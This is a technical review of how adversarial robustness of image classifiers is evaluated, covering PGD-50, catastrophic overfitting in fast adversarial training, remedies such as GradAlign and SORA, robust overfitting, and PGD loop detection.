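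That comparison used different attacks from PGD-50-10. On CIFAR-10 the attack was 20 steps with 10 restarts, or 200 gradients per image. PGD-50-10 uses 500, so it should do at least as well. On MNIST the attack was 100 steps with 50 restarts, or 5,000 gradients per image, so its success is weak evidence of how well an attack with a tenth of the computation would do. This weakness on MNIST matters less for the 2020 study's own results, which were on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers.

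A more serious limitation is that Mądry and colleagues had trained both challenge networks with many-step PGD, which tends to produce a smooth loss surface. Fast training can produce a much rougher one, on which the gap between PGD and the best attacks may exceed 2 points. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also evaluated their networks with AutoAttack, so they did not depend on the challenge results alone. Even a 2-point error is large compared with many differences between training methods, such as the 0.12 points between one-step training and retrained free training in Wong and colleagues' table.

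Andriushchenko and Flammarion also changed the step size from a fixed 2/255 to a quarter of the budget, or ε/4. The two are the same at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, but they tested budgets from 1/255 to 16/255. With a budget of 1/255, a step of 2/255 would move a pixel value from one edge of the allowed range to the other, so the attack could never settle on a value in between. With a budget of 16/255, the same step would be an eighth of the budget.

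They warned in their appendix that evaluating a network in half precision can make it look more robust than it is. Half precision stores numbers in 16 bits instead of the usual 32, which makes training faster. Like Wong and colleagues, they trained in half precision, but they always evaluated in single precision. They attributed the misleading results to inaccurate gradients. Gradients can become inaccurate because half precision rounds any number much smaller than about 0.00000006 to zero. When a network is very confident in the correct label, many of its gradients may be that small. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD leaves those pixel values unchanged, and more steps from the same point don't help. This is a form of gradient masking caused by the test's arithmetic, and the same network may fail once the evaluator computes the gradients accurately.

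None of this explains why the number should be exactly 50. Eight steps of ε/4 are enough to cross the full width of the budget, and how many more an attack needs depends on how rough the loss surface is, which varies between networks. The best evidence for 50 is Shafahi and colleagues' finding that 100 steps did no better than 50 on ImageNet. They did not test anything between 10 and 50, so 40 steps might have worked equally well. Researchers kept using 50 largely because it let them compare their results with earlier papers.

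### PGD-50 in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still report PGD-50, though often as a secondary result. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) uses AutoAttack and another strong set of attacks for its main comparison and gives three PGD-50 figures in a note. On CIFAR-10, the new method and an older one, NuAT, both scored 54.63%, and LIET, also older, scored 55.97%. The NuAT and LIET figures come from the benchmark by Pan and Yao.

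Pan describes the ordering under PGD-50 as similar to that under AutoAttack, but LIET fell from first place, with a lead of 1.3 points, to last. Under AutoAttack, the new method scored 50.45%, NuAT 50.10% and LIET 49.99%. These differences are small, and the gap between LIET and NuAT is within the variation between training runs. All three methods scored at least 4 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-50, so PGD-50 missed adversarial examples for at least 4% of the test images.

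Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, based their training setup on that of Wong and colleagues but left PGD-50 out of their main results, reporting mainly PGD-10 and AutoAttack. SORA is a one-step training method that adjusts its step size to the curvature of the loss. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, it scored 45.6% under PGD-10 in one experiment and 35.5% under AutoAttack in another with the same network design. This 10-point gap makes the PGD-10 score a poor estimate of robustness. PGD-10 may still be good enough for comparing versions of the method, as Teymourian and colleagues did when they found that removing the step-size adjustment lowered the PGD-10 score to 17.2%.

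PGD-10 is also common for monitoring networks during training. Pan ran it on 1,000 held-out images after every pass through the training data and kept the version of the network with the highest score. That takes 10,000 gradients each time, whereas PGD-50-10 on the same images would take up to 500,000. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) also selects its best networks by PGD-10 accuracy. Wong and colleagues had earlier run just 5 steps on a single batch to detect a sudden loss of robustness. A short attack is enough to detect a collapse to nearly zero but is less suitable for a final measurement. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025), which studies networks pretrained on other data, nevertheless uses PGD-10 as its measure of robust accuracy.

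The name PGD-50 can refer to quite different attacks. Shafahi and colleagues used one run with steps of 1/255 on ImageNet, while Andriushchenko and Flammarion used ten runs with steps of ε/4. Pan gives neither a step size nor a number of restarts alongside the three PGD-50 figures. In Wong and colleagues' ImageNet tests, using ten starts instead of one lowered accuracy by up to 1.1 points, nearly as much as LIET's lead under PGD-50.

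## Networks that resist one attack step and fail at fifty

Wong and colleagues reached 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a single attack step in training, but small changes to the settings produced networks with a robust accuracy of zero. They named this failure catastrophic overfitting. The networks lose their robustness within one or two epochs (passes through the training images), while their accuracy under the one-step training attack rises.

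The runs below differed only in the training attack's starting point and step size. The budget was 8/255, the test was PGD-50-10, and each figure is an average over three runs.

| Start of the training attack | Step size | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Perturbation from the previous batch | 8/255 | 86.02% | 42.37% |
| Random point | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
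| Random point | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random point | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

The two failed networks were about as accurate on unaltered images as the others, so clean accuracy can't be used to detect the failure. Robust accuracy rose with the step size up to 10/255, the best setting, but was 0% at step sizes above 11/255.

The best setting, a random start with a step of 1.25 times the budget, can still fail with a larger budget, a different dataset or longer training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it worked on CIFAR-10 up to a budget of 9/255 but scored 0% at 10/255. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, it had already failed at 8/255, with 95.38% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy. Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, used a random start and a step of 10/255 on CIFAR-10. They trained for 200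 epochs, where Wong and colleagues had used 30, and measured 0.1% accuracy under PGD-50 with 10 restarts.

### The collapse in one training run

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked a ResNet-18 during FGSM training with no random start. Just before epoch 23, its test accuracy was 43.5% under FGSM and 40.1% under PGD. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% above the loss under FGSM, so one step was nearly as good an attack as many. Then PGD accuracy fell to 0.0% and FGSM accuracy jumped to 86.7%. Tested with FGSM alone, the network would have appeared about twice as robust as before.

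They also tracked a quantity they call gradient alignment:

E[ cos( ∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η) ) ]

Here η is a random point within the budget, and the cosine compares the direction of the gradient at the image with its direction at the perturbed copy. It is 1 if the gradient points the same way throughout the budget and 0 if the two gradients are at right angles. This cosine fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within about an epoch. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations also dropped, so the two attacks were no longer moving the image in similar directions.

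A collapsed network can be more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. Kim and colleagues measured 95.1% accuracy under FGSM and 84.5% on clean images. When they attacked only the images that the network had classified correctly, accuracy was 84.4%, so the full attack must have corrected the network's answer on about 11 of every 100 images. One plausible reason is that FGSM computes its gradient from the correct label, so the pattern it adds may reveal that label to a network trained on many such patterns.

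### How training bends the loss surface

FGSM relies on the loss being close to linear within the perturbation budget, which is roughly true early in training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that gradient alignment is at least 0.5 in a one-layer network with random weights, in the limit of many filters and image patches. Their ResNet-18 started at 0.85.

Each update then lowers the loss at one point per image, the corner of the budget that the FGSM step reaches. The network can do this by becoming robust along the whole path to that corner, or by bending the loss surface so that the loss is low at the corner but high somewhere before it. The training loss can be equally low either way, because it never includes the points along the path.

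Once the loss surface has become curved, FGSM's single step lands beyond the vulnerable region, as it did in the one-pixel example. The resulting image is no longer adversarial, so training on it doesn't remove the errors at smaller perturbations. PGD takes shorter steps, so it can stop inside the region that FGSM jumps over.

Kim and colleagues plotted a network's predictions along the FGSM direction for a picture of a dog. Before the collapse, the network classified every point correctly. After one more update, it misclassified a stretch partway along, though it still answered "dog" at the full step. The stretch widened with further training. To measure how common this was, they took the images that a network classified correctly both unaltered and after the full FGSM step. They then tried 100 step lengths in the same direction and calculated the share of these images that the network misclassified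 at some shorter step. They call this share distortion.

In a 200-epoch run, distortion first appeared at epoch 22, when accuracy under 7-step PGD fell sharply. It disappeared between epochs 45 and 72, and robustness came back. Robustness then collapsed again and did not recover. Networks trained with two or more PGD steps never had distortion.

Two other groups found the vulnerable region at a similar distance. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, varied the length of the FGSM step on a network that had collapsed at epoch 13. Steps of about 20% of the full length, or 1.6/255 at a budget of 8/255, lowered accuracy the most. In 2026, Teymourian and colleagues tested a collapsed network with FGSM steps of many sizes. Accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 and was high again at 6/255, while steps against the gradient gave high accuracy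 at 2/255 and low accuracy at 6/255. The group calls this epsilon overfitting because the network does well at some perturbation sizes and badly at others.

### What overshooting leaves unexplained

Kim and colleagues blamed the collapse on the fixed length of the training perturbation, not its direction. Some measurements by Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli are hard to reconcile with this explanation. They resumed training from the epoch before a collapse and tested the network repeatedly as it trained, with 196 batches per epoch. The network was robust up to batch 140. Between batches 140 and 392, its accuracy under 10-step PGD fell to zero, but its accuracy under FGSM rose for every step length they tried. Short steps became more harmful than long ones only after batch 392.

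So for more than an epoch, the FGSM step had few errors to overshoot. Most of the errors that PGD found must have lain off the FGSM line, and the stretch of errors along that line appeared later. This fits the fall in gradient alignment better than it fits an overly long step, because the first gradient no longer pointed towards the errors.

The second experiment used a one-step version of DeepFool, an attack that estimates the distance to the nearest wrong answer and moves about that far, so the length of its perturbations varies from image to image. Robust accuracy still collapsed during training, but more slowly, starting to fall around epoch 36 and reaching zero around epoch 65. Longer perturbations remained more harmful than shorter ones throughout. The distance estimate failed, shrinking until the perturbations no longer worked. A fixed perturbation length may speed up the collapse,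 but it isn't necessary for it.

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli define catastrophic overfitting as a sudden rise in accuracy under the weaker attack used in training, together with a sudden fall in accuracy under a stronger attack, on both training and test images. They do not mention FGSM or step length in the definition.

### A collapse caused by one filter

Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse in a network small enough to inspect. It had one layer of four filters, each computing weighted sums over 3-by-3 pixel patches across the image. Under FGSM training at a budget of 10/255, the network collapsed around epoch 6.

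One of the four filters had turned into a version of the Laplace filter, an edge detector that amplifies fine noise. Its weights kept growing, as did the weights connecting its output to the rest of the network. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion set this filter to zero, gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71, about its level before the collapse.

The filter feeds the same kind of on-or-off unit as in the verified MNIST networks, and the gradient flows only through units that are on. On a clean image, the filter's output was mostly negative, so most of its units were off. Faint random noise turned nearly half of them on. If all the units have equal weight in the result, the alignment for a single filter is

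(units on in both images) / √(units on in the first × units on in the second)

Suppose 10 of 1,000 units are on for the clean image and 500 are on after the noise is added. At most 10 can be on in both cases, so the alignment is at most 10/√5,000, or about 0.14. The gradient at the clean image passes through only those 10 units, so it carries almost no information about the hundreds that switch on a short distance away.

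The researchers could not find particular filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks. The small network also collapses, so depth and a large number of weights are not necessary, but larger networks may fail in a different way.

### Two explanations of the random start

Wong and colleagues thought a random start helped by making the training perturbations more varied. FGSM from the original image changes every value by the full budget, up or down, so the network never trains on smaller changes. With a random start, many values change by less than that. As evidence, they compared the perturbations PGD found on a robust network and on a collapsed one. On the collapsed network, more of the changes lay between zero and the edge of the budget, sizes that were missing from its training.

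Andriushchenko and Flammarion argued that the random start matters because it makes the perturbation shorter, and a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. They derived the root-mean-square change per value for a step size α:

√( −α³/(6ε) + α²/2 + ε²/3 )

With a budget of 8/255, the root-mean-square size of the perturbation is 6.5/255 for a step of 8/255 and 7.1/255 for a step of 10/255. For a step of 16/255 it is the full 8/255, because a step of twice the budget takes every value to an edge wherever it started. The failure at 16/255 therefore fits both explanations, since the perturbations have no values between the two edges and are as long as FGSM's.

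Two experiments at a budget of 8/255 distinguish between the explanations. In the first, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with 10-step PGD but moved every value of the finished perturbation to the nearer edge of the budget, which removed the intermediate values. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training. In the second, they trained with FGSM from the original image, without any randomness, and shortened the step to 7/255. Robust accuracy was 45.35%, compared with 45.60% with a random start and a step of 10/255. FGSM with the full step of 8/255 reached 36.35%. The second experiment relied on early stopping, which keeps a version of the network from before any collapse.

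Both results are evidence that in-between values are not needed. But the explanation based on step length also has problems. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained for 200 epochs with shortened FGSM steps and kept the final network. A step of 5/255 gave 36.38%, but 6/255 gave 0.11% and 7/255 gave 0.03%. A slightly shorter step may only delay the collapse.

They then tested the effect of length directly by taking perturbations from a random start and stretching them to the same overall length as FGSM's. When the original step was at most three-quarters of the budget, the network did not collapse. At three-quarters, final robust accuracy was 36.4%, compared with 0% for FGSM. Stretched perturbations from smaller steps point more towards the random start and less along the gradient signs, so direction matters as well as length.

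They also left out the clipping after the random start and the step. The best network's robust accuracy rose from 43.57% to 47.56%, and the largest budget without a collapse rose from 8/255 to 11/255. Yet leaving out the clipping makes the perturbations longer. If the gradient sign is unrelated to the starting point, the root-mean-square change is about 9.2/255 at a budget of 8/255, compared with 8/255 for FGSM. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a random start works only by shortening the perturbation.

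In their tests, the variety of the perturbations explained the collapse no better. They computed the gradient at one random point and took the step from another, which left the perturbations about as varied as before. The further they moved the first point towards an independently chosen one, the earlier the network collapsed. They concluded that none of the hypotheses they tested fully explains the collapse.

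The training images also affect how easily a network collapses. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) divided CIFAR-10 into subsets by the size of the images' gradients and trained a network on each. As the step size grew, the networks trained on images with large gradients collapsed first.

One result on ImageNet fits neither explanation. At a budget of 6/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the network trained with a random start collapsed after about three epochs and finished at 0.1%, while the one trained with plain FGSM finished at 20.6%. They did not repeat the ImageNet runs with other seeds because of the computation required, so this reversal may be due to chance.

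### Penalising the bend with GradAlign

Andriushchenko and Flammarion turned gradient alignment into a training penalty, called GradAlign:

λ · E[ 1 − cos( ∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η) ) ]

They add this term to the FGSM training loss. It is zero when the two gradients point the same way and grows as they diverge, so training now penalizes curvature in the loss surface. The weight λ was 0.2 at a budget of 8/255 and 2 at 16/255. Some or all of the runs still collapsed if λ was too small, and robust accuracy declined slowly if it was too large.

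These are the PGD-50-10 results on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs without early stopping:

| Training | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| FGSM, random start | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| 2-step PGD | 48.43% | 9.92% |
| 2-step PGD with GradAlign | 47.76% | 29.80% |
| 10-step PGD | 50.04% | 33.24% |

The GradAlign penalty is most useful at the larger budget, where one-step training fails without it and 2-step training is unreliable. At 8/255 it offers little, because adding a second attack step instead gave slightly higher robust accuracy and should take less time. Two-step training requires three gradients per batch, compared with two for FGSM training, whereas GradAlign made training about three times slower than FGSM. GradAlign is slower because its penalty contains gradients, which must themselves be differentiated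 to compute the weight update.

A penalty on gradients could cause gradient masking, so Andriushchenko and Flammarion also ran AutoAttack at 8/255. The GradAlign network scored 44.54% and the random-start network 42.80%. Both lost between 2 and 3 points, and GradAlign stayed ahead. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tried a simpler penalty on the size of the gradient, which scored 46.69% at 8/255 but only 13.64% at 16/255, with large differences between runs. They think GradAlign did better because it compares only gradient directions.

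Kim and colleagues proposed a remedy that needs no extra gradients. It tries typically two to four points along the FGSM direction and trains on the nearest one that the network gets wrong. With three points, the network had 33.9% robust accuracy after 200 epochs, compared with 40.5% for 7-step PGD training, and training took about a third as long.

### PertAlign and SORA

Teymourian and colleagues wanted the warning without the cost. Their signal, PertAlign, is also a cosine between two gradients:

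cos( ∇ₓL(x′), ∇ₓL(x′ + δ) )

PertAlign uses one gradient at the random starting point x′ and another at the finished training example. One-step training already computes the first to make the attack, and the second comes from the backward pass of the weight update, as in free training. PertAlign therefore doesn't need the additional gradient at a random point that gradient alignment requires. It also measures the loss surface along the direction of the attack, where the surface matters most for training.

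In an FGSM run on CIFAR-10, PertAlign began to fall at batch 3775, and FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated around batch 3825. If a batch holds 128 images, as in the setup of Wong and colleagues, PertAlign began to fall about an eighth of an epoch before the separation. Gradient alignment began to fall at the same batch as PertAlign, although Teymourian and colleagues say that PertAlign gives earlier warning than other measures. In this run, PertAlign's clear advantage over gradient alignment is that it takes less compute.

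Their training method, SORA, uses the same two gradients to set the step size. Let g be the gradient at the start of the step and g′ the gradient at the end. SORA keeps a running average v of

sign(g)·g′ / ‖g‖₁

The denominator is the sum of the absolute values in g, which is also the slope of the loss along the step at its start. The numerator is the slope at the end. If v is 1, the loss is climbing as steeply at the end of the step as at the start. If v is 0, the step has reached a peak, and if v is negative, it has gone past the peak.

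When the slope changes at a steady rate, it drops from 1 to v over a step of length α and reaches zero at α/(1 − v). SORA uses this rule with a constant on top:

α* = min( α_max, 0.02/(1 − v) )

The constant is 5.1/255 and the maximum is twice the budget. At a budget of 8/255, a v of 0 gives a step of 5.1/255, a v of 0.5 gives about 10/255, and any v above about 0.68 gives the maximum of 16/255. SORA then draws a separate step size between zero and α* for every pixel value. To avoid extra computation, it applies the result to the next batch, on the assumption that the network has barely changed in between.

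On CIFAR-10, SORA used the maximum step almost throughout, so most of the benefit there must come from the random sampling. On PathMNIST, a medical image dataset that is much harder for one-step training, it kept changing the step. N-FGSM, which adds more random noise and skips the clipping, scored 1.90% there under AutoAttack, and a method that penalises abnormal training examples scored 1.89%, compared with SORA's 35.5%. Teymourian and colleagues ran the rival methods with fixed settings from earlier papers, which could have put them at a disadvantage, but they also searched for better settings and report finding none that worked on PathMNIST without a large loss elsewhere. Leaving out the clipping had looked like a good remedy on CIFAR-10, so success on one dataset is weak evidence that a method prevents the collapse in general.

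### How many steps expose the collapse

Ten steps are usually enough to detect the collapse. Kim and colleagues tracked it with 7 steps, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli used 10, and Wong and colleagues' single-batch check used 5. The networks these groups studied were vulnerable on so many inputs that even a short attack was almost certain to reveal the problem. Kim and colleagues' collapsed network, for example, had 0.1% accuracy under PGD-50 and 0.0% under AutoAttack.

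The errors are also only about 1.6/255 from the image, so a PGD step of 2/255 can reach them almost immediately. Perturbation size is a sign of the collapse, because attacks that recompute the gradient tend to end up nearer the original image.

*Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (2020) used the size of the perturbation from a two-step Frank-Wolfe attack to detect the collapse. At each step, the attack moves part of the way towards a corner of the budget, chosen by the signs of the current gradient. If the signs stay the same, the moves add up to a large perturbation. If many of them flip, the moves partly cancel and the perturbation is small. In an FGSM run that began to collapse around epoch 23, the average perturbation size fell along with robust accuracy. The two-step attack showed this drop even though it fooled the network on only 16% of images.

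One attack step is too few, even with a better step length. FGSM with a step of 2/255 would have shown that the networks tested by Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli and by Teymourian and colleagues were not robust in their final state. But during the roughly 250 batches in which PGD accuracy was falling to zero, FGSM was becoming less effective at every step length, so a shorter step would have suggested that robustness was improving.

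Adversarial examples made for another network can't replace an attack on the network itself either. Kim and colleagues tested their networks on PGD-50 images made to fool a separate, ordinarily trained network. The collapsed network still classified 80.8% of them correctly, only 3 points below the 83.8% for a network trained with 7-step PGD. An attack has to use a network's gradients, or query it directly, to find errors specific to that network.

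Fifty steps therefore leave a margin of safety for detecting this failure. The extra steps are worth running once, on the finished network, because a less complete collapse or a rougher loss surface could take more steps to exploit, as logit pairing did. PGD-50 still misses some collapses, including some in the 2026 comparison of fast training methods.

Wong and colleagues stopped training when the network's robustness collapsed on their 5-step check, and kept the earlier network. For FGSM from the original image, this raised robust accuracy from 0.00% to 38.86%, but clean accuracy was 71.14%, compared with 85.18% for the full run. For the step of 16/255, robust accuracy was 40.38% and clean accuracy was 70.93%. The networks that were stopped early missed the last part of training, when clean accuracy would have risen further.

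### Robust overfitting

Adversarially trained networks can also lose robustness more gradually, for reasons unrelated to a weak attack. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 network with multi-step PGD and tested it throughout with 10-step PGD. Robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after epoch 100, when they first lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of the weight updates. By the end of training, it had dropped to 48.6%, even though the loss on attacked training images kept falling.

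This is robust overfitting. As in ordinary overfitting, the network fits its training images more and more closely and does worse on new ones. Rice and colleagues also found it on other datasets. Between its best point and the end of training, robust accuracy fell by 6.6 points on SVHN, 6.7 on CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and 22.8 on ImageNet at a budget of 4/255. These drops may be slightly overstated, because the researchers picked the best point using the test images.

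Robust overfitting is an accuracy gap between training and test images under the same attack, so an evaluator can detect it with the attack used in training. Catastrophic overfitting is an accuracy gap between different attacks on the same images. A network with this problem fails under PGD even on its training images, while its FGSM accuracy stays high even on test images.

Preventing catastrophic overfitting does not prevent robust overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained networks using FGSM with GradAlign for between 30 and 250 epochs. The networks trained for longer had slightly lower robust accuracy on test images, which is the pattern of robust overfitting, but they did not collapse even after 200 epochs.

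Early stopping helps with both catastrophic and robust overfitting, but they need different checks. A few PGD steps on a training batch are enough to detect catastrophic overfitting. Robust overfitting has to be checked on images held out from training, because accuracy on attacked training images keeps improving. The stopping point can also matter as much as the method. Rice and colleagues got 56.8% accuracy under attack from ordinary PGD training stopped at its best point. The published figure for TRADES, a newer method that researchers had regarded as a substantial improvement, was 56.6% against the same attack.

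## Networks whose accuracy levels off as steps increase

On many adversarially trained networks, robust accuracy barely falls after the first few dozen PGD steps. An evaluator can check this by plotting robust accuracy against the number of steps. Carlini and colleagues advise doing so on at least a few inputs and adding steps until the curve is flat. They also advise doubling the number of steps, which is a quick version of the same test.

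The guide also gives a rough idea of where the curve should flatten. The number of steps an attack needs is generally proportional to the budget and inversely proportional to the step size. On CIFAR-10 or ImageNet with a budget of 8/255, according to the guide, gradient-based attacks should converge in under 100 or 1,000 steps with a step size of 1, which presumably means 1/255. By the same rule, that is equivalent to 50 or 500 steps of 2/255. PGD-50 is at the bottom of this range, so evaluators can't assume that 50 steps are enough. The guide also mentions a defence that took a million steps to attack.

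### A network tested with 2,500 steps

In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues reported a CIFAR-10 network that was fairly robust even though they trained it without attacks. They took an adversarially trained network and, for each training photograph, generated a new image that produced nearly the same values in that network's last internal layer. They then trained a fresh network on the new images in the ordinary way. Its robust accuracy was 48.27%, compared with 4.49% for a network trained the same way on the original photographs.

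A weak attack could have produced the same result, so they increased the number of PGD steps, up to 2,500, until accuracy stopped falling. They also ran 1,000 steps with a different loss function and searched over step sizes for both attacks. Accuracy levelled off at 48.27% with either loss, and no setting lowered it by more than 2 points.

Ilyas and colleagues limited the l2 norm of the perturbation (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) to 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the image's 3,072 values, this budget allows a change of only about 1.2/255 to each. The 48.27% is therefore not comparable with results at the usual budget of 8/255.

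### A curve from 1 to 200 steps

Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, plotted a curve at the usual budget. Their defence, A3, is a small module that rescales the signals inside a network. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without it and attacked both versions with 1 to 200 steps of PGD. Both curves fell as the steps increased, and the gap between them stayed about the same. They give exact figures for three attacks:

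| Network | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 56.96% | 49.12% | 47.51% |
| Adversarial training with A3 | 62.43% | 58.66% | 57.01% |

Increasing the number of steps from 20 to 100 lowered accuracy by about 1.6 points on each network. Some of that drop may be due to the small step size of 0.8/255. At that size, an attack needs all 20 steps of the shorter run to move a value from one edge of the budget to the other. The 100-step attack can move a value by a total of 80/255, somewhat less than the 100/255 of PGD-50, which usually takes steps of 2/255.

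### The step at which each image fails

The shape of an accuracy curve depends on when individual images fail. Let S be the first step at which the network misclassifies an image. For a single run with any-iterate scoring, robust accuracy after T steps is

clean accuracy × (share of correctly classified images with S > T)

The curve is flat wherever few images have their first failure.

Durgule recorded these failure times for three small networks on Fashion-MNIST. Each test used 3,000 correctly classified images and 20 steps from one random start, at a budget of 0.1. The ordinarily trained network failed mostly on the first step. The network trained to withstand changes of 0.1 had failures spread over many steps. The network trained to withstand changes of 0.2 still classified a large group of images correctly after all 20 steps.

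Durgule concludes that failure times separate networks of different robustness more clearly than the average loss does. The two adversarially trained networks had similar losses at the end of the attack, 0.388 and 0.440, yet at a budget of 0.2 their robust accuracies were 8.4% and 68.2%. But the losses and failure times come from attacks at a budget of 0.1, where the same two networks scored 73.0% and 75.3%, so one would expect similar losses. Those scores imply that about 85% and 89% of the correctly classified images survived three restarts, so these images should make up most of both distributions.

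The study covers one easy dataset and one small network design, and with only 20 steps it can't show how many images would have failed later. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve networks from the RobustBench leaderboard for much longer, with up to 1,000 steps of size ε/4, starting from the original image. The budget ε was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Among the images that failed, the median number of steps to failure was 2 or 3 on every network, and the average was between 3 and 8.

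These averages limit how many images can have failed after step 50. On one CIFAR-100 network, WRN-70-16, the attack fooled 2,703 of the 10,000 test images in an average of 2.95 steps. Every failure takes at least 1 step, and a failure after step 50 takes at least 51, so at most 105 images can have failed that late. Stopping at 50 steps would therefore have overstated the 1,000-step accuracy by at most about 1 percentage point. For Improving_edm, another CIFAR-100 network, the average was 7.96 steps, and the same calculation gives a limit of 5.6 points.

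### Why PGD stops improving

PGD with a fixed step size can reach only a limited set of points. If it starts from the original image and moves in steps of ε/4, each pixel value has nine possible changes, from −ε to +ε. Pixels close to black or white have slightly different options because the image must stay valid. With 3,072 values there are still 9³⁰⁷² combinations, so the attack could in theory run almost forever without returning to an earlier point, but in practice it often returns to one within 100 steps.

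For example, suppose an image has two pixel values, the budget is 8, the step size is 2, and the loss rises towards a peak at changes of +11 to the first value and +5 to the second. The only misclassified points are close to that peak and outside the budget, so the image is robust.

| Step | First value | Second value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 |
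| 5 | 8 | 6 |
| 6 | 8 | 4 |

The first value reaches the edge of the budget, and clipping keeps it there. The second overshoots 5, turns back and overshoots again, so at step 6 the attack is back where it was at step 4.

Once the attack returns to a point it has already visited, it repeats the same loop of points. The network, the label and the step size are fixed, so each point depends only on the one before it. For example, if the attack is at the same point at steps 4 and 6, it will also be at the same point at steps 5 and 7. It has already tested every point in the loop without fooling the network, so it will never succeed, however many more steps it takes. This argument doesn't apply to attacks that change their step size or carry momentum from earlier steps, or to networks with random components.

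Doldo and colleagues found that loops like this are common on real networks. All the loops they observed were on the boundary of the budget, and many had a length of two. Loops of four or more points were more common on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than on ImageNet. For one CIFAR-10 image, the cosine similarity between the signs of successive gradients settled at about 0.7. This similarity equals 1 minus twice the share of signs that differ, so about 15% of the signs were flipping at each step. In a loop of length two, the remaining 85% of values must be stuck at the edge of the budget, since they would otherwise keep moving.

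Loops can also start late. For two images, the attack on Carmon2019, a CIFAR-10 network, began repeating itself only after 845 and 934 steps. A 50-step attack on those images would have ended long before it began revisiting points.

### Stopping the attack when it repeats itself

Doldo and colleagues used this to save computation. Their version of PGD stops as soon as the network misclassifies an image. Until then, it compares each new perturbation with all the earlier ones from the same run. If it finds a match, the attack has entered a loop, so it stops and counts the image as robust. Otherwise, it continues up to the usual limit.

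The result is guaranteed to be the same as that of ordinary PGD with the same limit and any-iterate scoring, because the program skips only steps that would have revisited points it had already tested. To save memory, the program stores a short numerical fingerprint of each perturbation instead of the full perturbation. Two different perturbations could in principle have the same fingerprint, which would stop the attack too early, but in the tests robust accuracy was identical to two decimal places on all twelve networks.

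The savings varied widely. On four of the five ImageNet networks, the method cut the total number of steps by 90% to 92%, and on the fifth by 42%. These are the results for the other seven networks, under their leaderboard names:

| Network | Accuracy, 500 steps | Accuracy, 1,000 steps | Median steps on surviving images | Steps saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Carmon2019 | 62.02% | 62.01% | 442 | 45.8% |
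| CIFAR-10, XCiT-L12 | 59.05% | 59.05% | 40 | 95.4% |
| CIFAR-10, R18_ddpm | 59.61% | 59.61% | 33 | 96.4% |
| CIFAR-100, XCiT-L12 | 38.93% | 38.93% | 37 | 95.6% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 48.19% | 48.19% | 34 | 96.2% |
| CIFAR-100, Improving_edm | 45.02% | 44.93% | 1,000 | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-100, Improving_trades | 40.30% | 40.22% | 1,000 | 1.7% |

The savings are relative to a version of PGD that already stops when it succeeds, so they come entirely from detecting loops. The two accuracy columns also show that doubling the steps from 500 to 1,000 lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 points on every network. The two largest drops were on the networks where the attack rarely entered a loop, so it was still reaching new points, a few of which were adversarial.

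On four of these networks, the median number of steps on surviving images was 40 or less. For at least half of those images, the attack had therefore entered a loop before step 50, and more steps from the same start could not have changed the result. On the four ImageNet networks with large savings, the median was between 72 and 88, so a 50-step attack would usually have ended before the loop began.

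The method also saves fewer steps when the limit is low. With a limit of 100 steps, it cut the total number of steps by 20% to 60% in several cases. With a limit of 50 on R18_ddpm, at least half of the surviving images would finish by step 33, which saves at least 17% of the steps spent on survivors. Checking for loops also takes time. On Carmon2019, the number of steps fell by 46% but the running time fell by only 35%, and on Improving_edm the attack became about 2% slower.

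### Cutting 100 steps to 40

Some researchers run fewer steps. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) tested a new final stage for robust networks, which classifies an image by its distance from a typical example of each class. With only one graphics card, Wang reduced the gradient attacks in AutoAttack from their default of 100 steps to 40, a setting taken from earlier work. The argument was that vulnerable images usually fail early and that extra steps rarely succeed on the rest. The failure times that Doldo and colleagues measured support this for ordinary PGD.

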